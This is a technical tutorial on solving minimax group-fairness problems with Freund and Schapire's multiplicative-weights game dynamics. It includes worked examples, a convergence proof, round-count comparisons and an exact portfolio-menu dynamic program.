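# Solving minimax group-fairness problems with no-regret game dynamics

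## The problem of doing best by the worst-off group

Minimax group fairness is a standard for decisions that affect several groups of people. Under this standard, the best decision leaves the worst-off group as well off as possible. An investment firm faces such a decision when it designs a handful of portfolios for customers who tolerate different amounts of risk. So does a bank that trains one model to predict default for all its applicants. There are usually far too many possible choices to list, and a choice that suits one group can serve another badly.

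Computer scientists often solve these problems approximately by simulating a repeated game. In each round, one player shifts weight onto the groups that are doing badly, and the other picks the choice that does best under the current weights. The choices collected over all rounds form the solution. The dynamics are called "no-regret" because, averaged over many rounds, the player who sets the weights does almost as well as the best fixed weighting would have done in hindsight.

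### Options, groups and losses

The designer is the person or body that chooses among options, such as sets of portfolios or trained models. Each option gives every person a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better, and a group's loss is the average over its members. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) defines group loss this way for prediction models and allows groups to overlap, so a designer can protect women, an ethnic minority, and the women within that minority. L(x, k) denotes the loss of group k under option x. The minimax objective is to make the largest group loss as small as possible.

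Minimising the average loss over the whole population is a different aim, because a large group's gain can outweigh a small group's harm. Equalising losses is also different, because it accepts losses of 0.7 and 0.7 for two groups even when another option gives them 0.6 and 0.3. Diana and colleagues point out that no group does worse under a minimax solution than under an equalised one.

Two options and two groups are enough to show most of what matters.

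| Choice | Loss of group 1 | Loss of group 2 | Largest group loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Option B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3 (expected losses) | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 |

If group 1 makes up more than five ninths of the population, option A has the lower average loss, so a designer who looks only at the average will choose A and leave group 2 with a loss of 0.8. Option B is better under the minimax objective because its largest group loss is 0.6.

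The designer can lower the worst-off group's expected loss further by choosing between A and B at random. If A is chosen with probability p, the expected loss is 0.6 − 0.4p for group 1 and 0.3 + 0.5p for group 2. Raising p helps group 1 and hurts group 2, so the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal. This happens at p = 1/3, where both groups have an expected loss of 7/15, or about 0.467. Randomizing helps here because each option is better for a different group. If one option were better for both groups, no mixture could beat choosing it alone.

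A probability distribution over options is a randomised solution, and the smallest achievable value of the largest expected group loss is the minimax value, V:

V = min over p of max over k of Σₓ p(x) L(x, k)

Here p ranges over all distributions on the options and k over the g groups.

The solution depends on what the designer counts as a loss. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) contrasts worst-group loss with each group's gap to the best it could have had, and with the share of its possible improvement that it obtains. If the gap is used as the loss, A's entries become 0 and 0.5 and B's become 0.4 and 0. The best mixture then puts probability 4/9 on A instead of 1/3, and each group's expected gap is 0.222. Only the numbers in the table have changed, so any method that solves one version solves the other.

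### When a mixture is a remedy

The figure of 0.467 is an expected loss, calculated before an option is drawn. Diana, Dick and colleagues (2020) distinguish two standards of fairness in *Algorithms and Learning for Fair Portfolio Design*. A solution is fair ex ante if it minimises the largest expected group loss, and fair ex post if it is a single option that minimises the largest group loss people actually bear. The mixture in the table is fair ex ante, but whichever option is drawn, one group bears a loss of 0.6 or 0.8.

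Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, express the contrast as the maximum of the expected costs versus the expectation of the maximum cost. The expected maximum is always at least as large. For the mixture, it is 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.667, which is worse than the 0.6 that option B guarantees. No mixture can beat the best single option on this measure, because the expected maximum is an average of the options' worst-group losses, and the best option has the lowest of these.

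In their example, two people live two units apart and need one facility. Building it at one person's home, chosen by a coin toss, gives each an expected distance of 1, the same as building it halfway between them. The two options are therefore equally good ex ante, but after the toss one person always has to travel 2 units, which is a reason not to rely on the ex ante standard alone. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) gives a similar case, in which giving two items to the winner of a coin toss is fair ex ante, even when each person could have had one.

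Repetition removes much of the difficulty. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) considers two equally good candidates for one position. A single coin toss leaves one of them with nothing, but if they compete many times and a coin decides each time, each wins about half. Similarly, a designer who redraws between A and B three hundred times will use A about a hundred times, and both groups will bear an average loss near 0.467. A fixed rota of A, B, B gives exactly that average without randomness. Repeated draws are also easier to check than a single one, because outsiders can test a long series statistically but can hardly verify that one decision was random, as the paper notes. Repetition helps a group only if its losses can offset one another over time, so it does not help a person who meets the system only once.

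A designer can also draw a model separately for each person. If a bank randomly picks model A or model B for each applicant, the average loss in a large group will be close to its expected value within a single day. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) objects that a randomised classifier may treat the same individual differently on different occasions. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes how applicants could exploit this. Suppose a bank approves everyone above an upper credit score, rejects everyone below a lower one, and decides at random for those in between. If applicants in the middle band can have the model rerun until it approves them, they will all get loans, and the lower score becomes the bank's only threshold. Fixing each applicant's draw in advance would prevent that.

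The case for using chance in a single decision is moral, and people disagree about it. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, build on the philosopher John Broome's account of claims. When several people have a claim to a good that only one can have, a chance of getting it gives the losers what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", while a fixed ranking overrides their claims. Some public schools and medical schools have admitted students by lottery, and health services have allocated COVID-19 treatments the same way.

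Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, discuss the standard example of one kidney and two patients with equal claims. Many people judge a fair lottery to be better than giving the kidney to either patient outright. A theory that values each outcome without regard to how likely it was cannot rank the lottery higher, because the two possible outcomes are equally good and the lottery only selects one of them. The question is whether a chance has value in itself, and people seem unsettled on it too. In a laboratory experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, the most common pattern was to choose the ex ante fair alternative beforehand and switch to the ex post fair one later.

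Even someone who accepts the kidney lottery might reject the mixture in the table. The kidney lottery doesn't make the outcome worse, since one patient goes without a kidney in any case. But if the mixture draws A, group 2 has a loss of 0.8, which is higher than any group's loss under B. For a single irreversible choice, such as where to build a city's only hospital, B is easier to defend unless the designer puts substantial weight on group 1's chance of a good result.

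### The same problem as a zero-sum game

A second player makes the problem easier to solve. In the setting that Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, use, one player picks a row of a matrix, the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the row player's loss. The game is zero-sum if the column player wants that loss to be as large as possible. Here the rows are the options and the columns are the groups. The designer picks a distribution p over options. The adversary picks weights w(k) on the groups, which are non-negative and sum to 1, and tries to maximise the weighted loss:

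Σₓ Σₖ p(x) w(k) L(x, k)

Minimising the worst weighted loss also minimises the worst group loss, so the adversary does not change the designer's goal. A weighted average of the group losses can never exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight is on the worst-off group. For any p, therefore, the largest weighted loss equals the largest expected group loss. In option B, for example, putting weight w on group 1 gives a weighted loss of 0.3 + 0.3w, which peaks at 0.6 when w = 1.

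Treating the problem as a game also lets us consider what happens when the adversary moves first. Suppose neither player may randomise. If the designer moves first, the best choice is B, and the adversary answers with group 1, for a loss of 0.6. If the adversary moves first, the designer answers group 1 with A, for a loss of 0.2, and group 2 with B, for a loss of 0.3. The adversary therefore names group 2, so moving second reduces the designer's loss by 0.3, from 0.6 to 0.3.

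John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this advantage vanishes once both players may randomise. For every finite matrix,

min over p of max over w = max over w of min over p = V

where the quantity inside is the weighted loss. The designer has a mixture that keeps the loss at or below V against any weights, and the adversary has weights that keep it at or above V against any mixture. Freund and Schapire obtain a short proof of the theorem from repeated play.

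The adversary's best weights in the table come from the same kind of calculation as before. With weight w on group 1, option A has a weighted loss of 0.8 − 0.6w and option B has a weighted loss of 0.3 + 0.3w, and the designer picks the option with the lower loss. The designer picks B at equal weights, for a loss of 0.45, and A at w = 2/3, for a loss of 0.4. The adversary does best at w = 5/9, where the two options tie at a loss of 0.467, the same value the designer's mixture reached.

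These weights also prove that the mixture is optimal. Under them, both options have a weighted loss of 0.467, and so does every mixture of the two. The worst-off group's loss is always at least the weighted average, so no mixture can bring it below 0.467. The weight 5/9 is also the population share at which A and B had the same average loss, because weighting the groups is equivalent to changing their proportions in the population. The adversary looks for the proportions under which even the best option has a high average loss.

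### Why linear programming does not settle it

A designer can solve a game as small as this one with a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. The program has one variable for the probability of each option and one more, v, for the bound on the loss. It minimises v subject to the constraint that each group's expected loss is at most v. Standard software solves such programs in time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

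The matrix can be too large to work with. There are seldom many groups, but an option is usually a combination of smaller choices, so the number of options grows quickly. A firm that picks 5 portfolios, each set at the risk limit of one of its 500 customers, has about 255 billion sets to consider. *Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (Becker, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2020) notes that when a campaign chooses which members of a network of n people to inform first, the linear program has a dimension of order 2ⁿ. For a hundred people that is more than 10³⁰ variables, too many for any computer to write down.

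A cleverer general algorithm cannot avoid the obstacle either. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* (Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2004) studies games whose payoff matrix is given implicitly by a small circuit that computes any entry. Finding the exact value of such a game is complete for the class EXP, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it in every case. Approximation is easier. The paper gives a randomised algorithm that finds nearly optimal strategies in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

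Some optimal mixture always uses no more options than there are groups, so the designer needs only a way to find the few rows that such a mixture uses, not the whole matrix. The natural way to look for them is to compute best responses. A best response is the option with the lowest weighted loss for the adversary's current weights. An oracle is a routine, assumed or built, that returns a best response or an approximation to one.

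Finding a best response is an ordinary optimisation problem with no fairness condition. The designer minimises the weighted sum of individual losses, where a person's weight is the sum of w(k)/n(k) over every group k they belong to, w(k) is the group's weight and n(k) is its number of members. For prediction models, Diana and colleagues define the oracle as a training routine that takes data points, a weight for each point and a loss function, and returns the model with the lowest weighted loss. Many fields had good algorithms for their own version of this task before researchers considered fairness.

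A single oracle call does not solve the problem. Even if the designer knew the weights 5/9 and 4/9, A and B would tie, so the oracle would return one or the other, and either one alone leaves some group with a loss of at least 0.6. The designer has to find the right weights and combine the oracle's answers in the right proportions.

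## The Freund and Schapire algorithm and its convergence bound

Freund and Schapire's algorithm finds the group weights and the mixture together by playing the game repeatedly. After T rounds, the designer's mixture consists of all T best responses, each with probability 1/T. The worst-off group's expected loss under this mixture exceeds the minimax value V by at most a constant times 1/√T.

### From weighted voting to repeated games

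The rule for moving the weights comes from research on prediction. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) asked how to combine a pool of yes-or-no predictors without knowing beforehand which are reliable. Every predictor starts with weight 1, and the combined prediction is the answer with more total weight. Whenever the combined prediction is wrong, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each predictor that erred by a fixed number β, at least 0 and less than 1. If β = 0, a single such error eliminates a predictor, so the pool can become empty if every predictor errs occasionally. If β is positive, unreliable predictors lose influence gradually. If the best predictor makes m mistakes, the number of mistakes in the combined prediction is at most a constant times the sum of m and the logarithm of the pool's size.

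In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1995) extended the rule from right-or-wrong predictions to any losses between 0 and 1, and called it Hedge. Their example is a gambler who splits a fixed stake among friends who bet on horses, and wants to do almost as well over a season as if the luckiest friend had placed every bet. A year later, in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, they replaced the friends with the rows of a game matrix and showed that the same rule approximately solves zero-sum games. Later work on fairness cites this paper for the method. Their journal article *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999) analyses the rule with relative entropy, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

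Learning a game by repeated play predates the Freund and Schapire algorithm. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, trace it to "fictitious play" in the early 1950s, in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. They describe multiplicative weights as a soft version of fictitious play that researchers in machine learning, optimisation and game theory have rediscovered many times.

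### The algorithm

The designer fixes the number of rounds T in advance and sets

η = √(2 ln g / T)

where g is the number of groups, at least two, and ln is the natural logarithm. The number η controls how strongly the adversary reacts to a single round. Every group starts with weight 1/g. Round t then has three steps:

1. The oracle returns an option xₜ with the lowest weighted loss, Σₖ wₜ(k) L(x, k).
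2. The designer computes the loss L(xₜ, k) of every group under that option.
3. The adversary multiplies each group's weight by (1 + η) to the power L(xₜ, k), then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

After round T, the solution is the mixture that draws one of x₁, …, x_T with equal probability, so an option that the oracle returned 30 times has probability 30/T.

Freund and Schapire write the update for a player who wants low losses. The player multiplies the weight of each choice by β raised to the power of that choice's loss, where β = 1/(1 + η). The adversary wants high group losses, so its own loss from group k is 1 − L(xₜ, k). It therefore multiplies the group's weight by β^(1 − L), which equals β(1 + η)^L. The constant β cancels when the weights are rescaled.

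The sign of the exponent is easy to get wrong. In their paper on portfolios, Diana and colleagues print the factor as β to the power of the group's loss, which takes weight away from groups with high losses. The adversary they describe targets the group with the highest loss, so the exponent needs the opposite sign. Under the printed rule, the designer in the two-option table would start with B. The adversary would then take weight off group 1, which B serves worse, so B would remain the best response in every later round.

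The adversary updates weights and the designer best-responds because there are few groups and many options. If the designer ran the update, it would need one weight per option, so the firm with 255 billion possible sets of portfolios would have to store and revise 255 billion numbers in every round. The adversary keeps only g weights, one per group, and to update them it needs only the losses under the option just played, not the whole matrix.

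### A hundred rounds on the two-option table

In the table from the previous section, option A gives the two groups losses of 0.2 and 0.8, and option B gives them 0.6 and 0.3. The designer prefers B when group 1's weight is below 5/9 (about 0.556) and A when it is above. With T = 100 and two groups, η is 0.118.

| Round | Weight on group 1 | Weighted loss of A | Weighted loss of B | Designer's answer |
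| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.450 | B |
| 2 | 0.508 | 0.495 | 0.453 | B |
| 7 | 0.550 | 0.470 | 0.465 | B |
| 8 | 0.558 | 0.465 | 0.467 | A |
| 9 | 0.542 | 0.475 | 0.462 | B |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.470 | 0.465 | B |
| 11 | 0.558 | 0.465 | 0.467 | A |

B hurts group 1 more than group 2, so each play of B moves a little weight to group 1. After seven plays of B, group 1's weight has passed 5/9, and the designer switches to A. A hurts group 2 more than group 1, and its gap of 0.6 is twice B's gap of 0.3, so one play of A undoes exactly two plays of B. From round 8 on, the designer's choices repeat in the order A, B, B.

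Over the hundred rounds, the designer plays A 31 times and B 69 times. Mixing A and B in those proportions gives group 1 an expected loss of 0.476 and group 2 one of 0.455. The larger loss is 0.009 above the minimax value of 0.467. The seven plays of B at the start account for the whole difference, and their share of the total shrinks as the run gets longer.

Neither option alone comes close to this, since each leaves some group with a loss of at least 0.6. The adversary's weights settle near 5/9, but there a small change in the weights switches the designer from one option to the other. The right proportions come from how often the designer plays each option, so the solution is the average of the plays, not the last one. Some other algorithms have a last play that converges, and *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) compares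 them with averaging methods on a minimax-fair classification problem.

Putting all the adversary's weight on whichever group has the highest total loss so far would work on this table, but it fails once there is a compromise option that is not the best option for either group. Suppose we add an option C that gives both groups a loss of 0.4, so that C alone is the minimax solution. The designer's best response is A when all the weight is on group 1 and B when it is all on group 2, so the designer never picks C, and no mixture of A and B brings the worst-group loss below 0.467. With multiplicative weights, the designer picks C in the first round, because at equal weights its loss is 0.4, compared with 0.45 for B and 0.5 for A. Both groups then have the same loss, so the weights don't change and the designer picks C in every round.

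*Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)*, a draft textbook by Roth, gives an example of how badly jumping can do against a hostile sequence of losses. A player has two choices, one of which has a loss of 1/2 in the first round. After that, the losses of both choices alternate between 0 and 1, with one at 0 whenever the other is at 1. A player who always picks the choice with the lowest total loss so far incurs a loss in every round, for a total of T − 1/2 over T rounds, while sticking to either choice gives a total of about T/2.

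### The adversary's online regret

A player's online regret is how much worse the player did over all rounds than the best fixed choice in hindsight. For the adversary, the best fixed choice is full weight on the group with the highest total loss. The bound to prove is that, for every group k,

(1/T) Σₜ L(xₜ, k) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ wₜ(j) L(xₜ, j) + Δ, where Δ = √(2 ln g / T) + (ln g)/T.

The left side is group k's average loss. The first term on the right is the average weighted loss the adversary obtained. Both parts of Δ go to zero as T grows.

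The proof follows the appendix of Freund and Schapire's 1996 paper and tracks the total weight before rescaling. Let uₜ(k) = 1 − L(xₜ, k) be the adversary's loss from group k in round t. Every group starts with raw weight 1, and in round t the adversary multiplies group k's raw weight by β to the power uₜ(k). Let Φₜ be the sum of the raw weights at the start of round t, so Φ₁ = g, and let mₜ = Σₖ wₜ(k) uₜ(k) be the adversary's weighted loss in that round.

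The total weight must fall whenever the adversary has a high loss. The curve β^u is convex, so between u = 0 and u = 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, which is 1 − (1 − β)u. Applying this to every group gives

Φₜ₊₁ ≤ Φₜ (1 − (1 − β) mₜ) ≤ Φₜ exp(−(1 − β) mₜ)

where the second step uses the fact that 1 − z never exceeds e^(−z). Over T rounds these factors multiply, and the final total is at most g · exp(−(1 − β) Σₜ mₜ).

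On the other hand, the total can never be less than the raw weight of any one group. Group k ends with β to the power U(k), where U(k) = Σₜ uₜ(k) is the loss the adversary would have had from full weight on group k throughout. Putting the two bounds together and taking logarithms gives

Σₜ mₜ ≤ [ U(k) ln(1/β) + ln g ] / (1 − β).

What remains is to choose β. For β between 0 and 1, ln(1/β) is at most (1 − β²)/(2β), an inequality that Freund and Schapire use in their 1995 paper. With β = 1/(1 + η), the coefficient of U(k) is then at most 1 + η/2, and 1/(1 − β) equals 1 + 1/η. Since U(k) is at most T,

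Σₜ mₜ − U(k) ≤ ηT/2 + (ln g)/η + ln g.

As η increases, the first term grows because an adversary that reacts strongly to each round overshoots, while the second shrinks because the adversary finds the worst-off group sooner. At η = √(2 ln g / T) the two terms are equal and sum to √(2T ln g). Dividing by T gives an average online regret of at most Δ. Replacing each u by 1 − L turns this into the inequality above, since the 1s cancel.

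The argument works however the options x₁, …, x_T are chosen, so the inequality holds even when the designer best-responds, picking each option with full knowledge of the adversary's current weights.

### Why the average of the answers is nearly optimal

The main result now takes two lines. Let x̄ stand for the mixture of all T answers.

1. The largest expected group loss under x̄ is max over k of (1/T) Σₜ L(xₜ, k), which is at most the average weighted loss plus Δ, by the bound on the adversary's online regret.
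2. The average weighted loss is at most V, because each best response costs at most V.

Together they give

largest expected group loss under x̄ ≤ V + Δ.

The second line follows from the definition of V. An optimal mixture has a weighted loss of at most V for any weights. That loss is an average over the mixture's options, so at least one option has a weighted loss of at most V under the current weights. The best response's weighted loss is no higher than that option's. In the hundred-round run, the best responses had weighted losses between 0.45 and 0.4651, always below the minimax value of 0.467.

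Roth points out that the proof still works if the designer plays any option whose weighted loss is at most V, which may be easier to find than a best response. If the oracle's answer can have a loss that exceeds the best response's by a fixed amount, that amount adds to Δ. If the oracle only guarantees a loss within a constant factor of the best response's, there is a multiplicative error as well.

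*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) and *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) state the theorem in a more symmetric form. If the two players have average online regrets of at most ν₁ and ν₂, then their average strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ν₁ + ν₂ by switching strategies. A designer who best-responds in every round has no positive online regret, so the bound depends only on the adversary's regret.

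#### Von Neumann's theorem from the same steps

A small change turns the proof above, which did not assume von Neumann's minimax theorem, into a proof of that theorem. Let V′ be the loss when the adversary announces weights first, which is the maximum over weights of the designer's lowest weighted loss. Seeing the weights first cannot increase the designer's loss, so V′ ≤ V.

For the other direction, run the algorithm. Each best response costs the lowest weighted loss under some particular weights, and V′ is the maximum of that quantity over all weights, so each best response costs at most V′. The largest expected group loss under x̄ is therefore at most V′ + Δ. But V is the smallest value that any mixture can achieve, so

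V ≤ V′ + Δ.

This holds for every T, and Δ goes to zero as T grows, so V = V′.

Freund and Schapire prove the result with the roles reversed, so the minimising player updates weights and the maximising player best-responds. Schapire and Bechara (2018), in the lecture notes *Theoretical Machine Learning*, write out and justify each inequality in that version. Abernethy and Zhang (2018), in *Zero-sum Game + Boosting*, reach the same conclusion by considering the average payoff over the rounds, first from one player's side and then from the other's.

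#### Which player's average, and how many options it contains

In the 1996 paper, the learner who updates the weights is the minimising player, and their average strategy is the approximate minimax strategy. The minimising player in the fairness problem is the designer, who best-responds, and this difference may confuse readers about whose average is the solution. Each player's average strategy is nearly optimal for that player, so the designer's average is still the right one to use.

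The designer's mixture also has an advantage over the other player's, which is that it contains at most T options, however many the designer had to choose from. This is because the designer plays one definite option per round. A firm that runs 461 rounds gets at most 461 sets of portfolios out of 255 billion. The number is usually smaller because the oracle returns some options more than once. On the two-option table, it is 2 after 100 rounds.

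After the run, the designer can often shrink and improve the mixture by solving a linear program for the best proportions of the options that appeared. The program is small enough to solve because it includes only those options. Its solution is at least as good as equal shares, and some optimal solution always uses at most g options. For the table, it returns A with probability exactly 1/3.

The adversary's average weights also show that no mixture can do much better than the one found, because every option has a weighted loss of at least V − Δ under them. Arora and colleagues prove that the player who updates weights can instead use the weights from a single round, the one in which the best responder did worst. In the fairness problem, this is the round whose best response has the highest weighted loss. The designer can't rely on a single round in the same way, because the individual answers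 can all be bad for some group.

### Boosting as the same game

Freund and Schapire used the theorem to explain boosting, a way of turning a poor prediction method into a very accurate one. Suppose a weak learning routine does slightly better than guessing, meaning that for some fixed γ > 0, it returns a rule with weighted error at most 1/2 − γ for any weights on a set of labelled examples. The booster calls the routine T times, and after each call it puts more weight on the examples that the new rule got wrong.

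In terms of the fairness problem, each training example is a group with one member. The booster is the adversary, the weak learner is the designer, and a group's loss is 1 if the rule misclassifies that example and 0 otherwise. Each rule the weak learner returns has an average loss of at most 1/2 − γ under the booster's weights, so by the two-line proof, every example's average loss over the T rules is at most 1/2 − γ + Δ. Once Δ is smaller than γ, fewer than half of the rules are wrong on any given example, and a majority vote classifies all the examples correctly. For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.1, Δ falls below γ after 1,517 rounds.

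The vote removes the randomness. A rule drawn from the mixture would still misclassify some examples up to half the time, but the majority makes no errors on the training set. Voting makes sense for yes-or-no predictions, but not for choosing a hospital's location. The guarantee also depends on the errors staying below one half, so a vote among minimax-fair classifiers won't necessarily have the same group losses as the mixture. A vote can turn a 40 percent chance of error for each person into no errors, but it can also turn a 60 percent chance into certain error.

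To use the 1996 boosting algorithm, the user must know γ in advance to set T and β. AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, adapts to the error of each new rule, so the user doesn't need to know γ.

### How many rounds, and how long they take

To get within ε of the minimax value, the designer picks T large enough that Δ ≤ ε. The main term in Δ is √(2 ln g / T), so T grows in proportion to (ln g)/ε². Halving ε takes about four times as many rounds, while going from 10 groups to 100 only doubles the rounds needed. T doesn't depend on the number of options.

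The constants depend on the analysis. Arora and colleagues use a simple choice of η and get 4(ln g)/ε² rounds. A more careful analysis gets the lowest count by replacing the straight-line bound in the proof with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of bounded quantities. If the adversary multiplies each weight by exp(s · L), the total online regret is then at most sT/8 + (ln g)/s. The best choice, s = √(8 ln g / T), makes the average online regret at most √(ln g / (2T)), so (ln g)/(2ε²) rounds are enough.

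| Analysis | 10 groups, ε = 0.05 | 1,000 groups, ε = 0.05 | 10 groups, ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arora and colleagues | 3,685 | 11,053 | 92,104 |
| Freund and Schapire | 1,934 | 5,800 | 46,512 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 461 | 1,382 | 11,513 |

These three upper bounds apply to nearly the same procedure, with slightly different step sizes. They do not establish whether any method can use fewer rounds.

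Diana and colleagues use the tightest of the three counts in their paper on prediction models, but they print the step size as 8 ln g / T, without the square root. With that value the bound becomes 1/8 + (ln g)/T, which stays above 0.125 however long the algorithm runs. Their pseudocode uses a different step size, which shrinks roughly like 1/√t, and starts each group at its share of the population instead of at 1/g. Freund and Schapire's 1995 analysis covers unequal starting weights by replacing ln g with ln(1/q) for a group that starts with weight q. With ten groups, one of which is 1 percent of the population, the tuned count for that group rises from 461 rounds to 922. Equal starting weights are the safer choice because small groups are often the ones a fairness method should protect.

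#### Losses on other scales

All these numbers are for losses between 0 and 1. If losses run from 0 up to B, the designer divides them by B before updating the weights, and the final error is B times larger when converted back. The algorithm therefore needs B² times as many rounds to be within ε on the original scale. The number of rounds depends on ε and B only through their ratio. For example, losses of up to 10 percentage points of return with an accepted error of half a point require the same 461 rounds as losses of up to 1 with an accepted error of 0.05.

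The bound allows negative losses. Roth notes that adding the same constant to every loss leaves online regret unchanged, so losses between −C₁ and C₂ behave like losses between 0 and C₁ + C₂. If a loss has no upper limit, no finite B exists, and the bound doesn't apply until the designer caps the loss or restricts the options.

#### The cost of a round

Each round needs one oracle call and one evaluation of the groups, followed by g multiplications. Total time is therefore

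T × (time for one best response + time to compute the g group losses).

The evaluation is usually quick. It computes each person's loss under one option and averages the losses within each group, counting a person who belongs to three groups in all three averages. Computing the best response takes most of the time. If it takes one second, 461 rounds take about eight minutes. If it requires training a model for an hour, 461 rounds take 19 days, and the 1,934 rounds required by the original constants would take 81 days. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), the number of oracle calls is also proportional to T.

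### When to stop

The designer can often stop long before round T, because the rounds played so far give an upper and a lower bound on the minimax value V. The upper bound is the largest expected group loss under the mixture of the best responses so far. The lower bound is the highest weighted loss that any best response has had so far, because the adversary could keep playing the weights from that round, and no option or mixture would have a lower weighted loss against them. Once the bounds differ by no more than ε, the mixture's largest expected group loss is within ε of V.

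The test needs no extra oracle calls, and the designer only has to track each group's running average loss and the highest best-response cost so far. It also never takes more than the planned T rounds, because by round T the average best-response cost is within Δ of the mixture's largest group loss, and the highest cost is at least the average.

In the hundred-round run on the two-option table, the mixture's largest group loss ends at 0.476 and the highest best-response loss is 0.465. The designer can conclude without knowing V that the mixture's largest group loss is at most 0.011 above optimal. The worst-case bound for two groups and T = 100 is 0.125, more than ten times as large.

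The saving is similar for a designer who plans ahead. For two groups and ε = 0.05, Freund and Schapire's constants give T = 582 rounds, which makes η smaller. With that η, the designer plays B for the first 16 rounds, and the test passes after round 38. With the larger η for T = 100, it passes after round 14.

The lower bound on V is valid only if the oracle returns a best response. Suppose a training routine returns a model with a weighted loss of 0.50 when 0.45 was possible. The designer would then record 0.50 as a lower bound on V, although V might be 0.46, and could stop with a mixture that is further from optimal than the test indicates. If the oracle has a proven limit on its error, subtracting that limit from the recorded loss makes the test valid again.

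## Investment portfolios, with an exact best response each round

The convergence bound assumes that the designer can find a best response in every round. An investment firm that offers a short menu of portfolios to many investors can do this. Diana and colleagues' paper on portfolio design gives a fast, exact algorithm for finding the best menu under any weighting of the investors.

### Risk limits and return shortfalls

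Each investor in the model has a risk limit τ, the largest standard deviation of returns they will accept. The firm works from the average returns and covariances of the assets, following Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of portfolio selection. These determine r(τ), the highest expected return of any portfolio with risk at most τ. A portfolio tailored to an investor with limit τ would have an expected return of r(τ).

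The firm offers only p portfolios. Each investor takes the highest-return portfolio within their risk limit. If every portfolio is too risky, the investor holds cash, which has no risk and earns nothing. An investor's return shortfall is the tailor-made return minus the return they get, and a group's loss is the average shortfall of its members.

The firm only needs to consider portfolios whose risk equals some investor's limit. If a portfolio's risk falls between two limits, the firm can raise the risk to the next limit up without lowering the return or taking away anyone's access. With 50 investors, this leaves about 2.1 million possible menus of 5 portfolios.

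Protecting the worst-off group can cost the other investors a lot. Suppose one cautious investor forms a group alone, 100 bolder investors form another, and the firm can offer only one portfolio. With a tailored portfolio, the cautious investor would earn 3 percent and the others 4 percent. A portfolio at the lower risk limit costs each bolder investor 1 percentage point. A portfolio at the higher limit costs them nothing, but the cautious investor has to hold cash and loses all 3 points. The first portfolio is better for the worst-off group, which loses 1 point instead of 3, but the average shortfall over all 101 investors is 0.99 points, compared with 0.03 for the second. Diana and colleagues use an example of this form to show that the ratio between the two averages can grow without bound as the larger group grows.

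### From group weights to investor weights

As with any best response, the firm minimises a weighted sum of individual losses in each round, and here the losses are the investors' shortfalls. Investor i's weight, vᵢ, is the sum of w(k)/n(k) over the groups that the investor belongs to, where w(k) is group k's weight and n(k) is its number of members. For example, suppose the adversary puts weight 0.7 on a group of 10 and 0.3 on a group of 40. An investor who is only in the first group has weight 0.07, one who is only in the second has 0.0075, and one who is in both has 0.0775. Given these weights, the firm can compute its best response without knowing who belongs to which group.

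### The dynamic program

The firm numbers the investors from the lowest risk limit to the highest. Let M(m, q) be the smallest weighted total shortfall of the first m investors when the firm offers them q portfolios. Suppose the riskiest of these portfolios is at the limit of investor z. Investors z to m all take it, because it has the highest return on the menu. Investors 1 to z − 1 can't hold it, so the other q − 1 portfolios have to serve them. That is the same problem with fewer investors and one portfolio fewer. Trying every z gives the recursion

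M(m, q) = min over z ≤ m of [ M(z − 1, q − 1) + Σ vᵢ (r(τᵢ) − r(τ_z)) ],

where the sum runs over investors z to m. With no portfolios everyone holds cash, so M(m, 0) is the weighted sum of the first m tailor-made returns.

Suppose four investors each have weight 1, their tailor-made returns are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the firm offers two portfolios. The recursion fills in this table of total shortfalls one row at a time.

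| Portfolios offered | Investor 1 only | Investors 1–2 | Investors 1–3 | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The last entry is the smallest of four candidate totals. The total shortfall is 8 if the riskier portfolio is at investor 1's limit, 5 at investor 2's, 2 at investor 3's and 3 at investor 4's. In the third case, investors 3 and 4 have a combined shortfall of 1, and the best single portfolio for investors 1 and 2 leaves them a combined shortfall of 1. Two menus achieve the minimum of 2, one with portfolios returning 1 and 4 and the other with portfolios returning 2 and 4.

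The table has about np entries, and the firm compares at most n values of z to fill each one. It computes running totals of vᵢ and vᵢ r(τᵢ) beforehand, so each comparison takes a fixed number of steps and the program runs in O(n²p) time. For 500 investors and 5 portfolios, this is about 1.25 million steps, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 255 billion menus.

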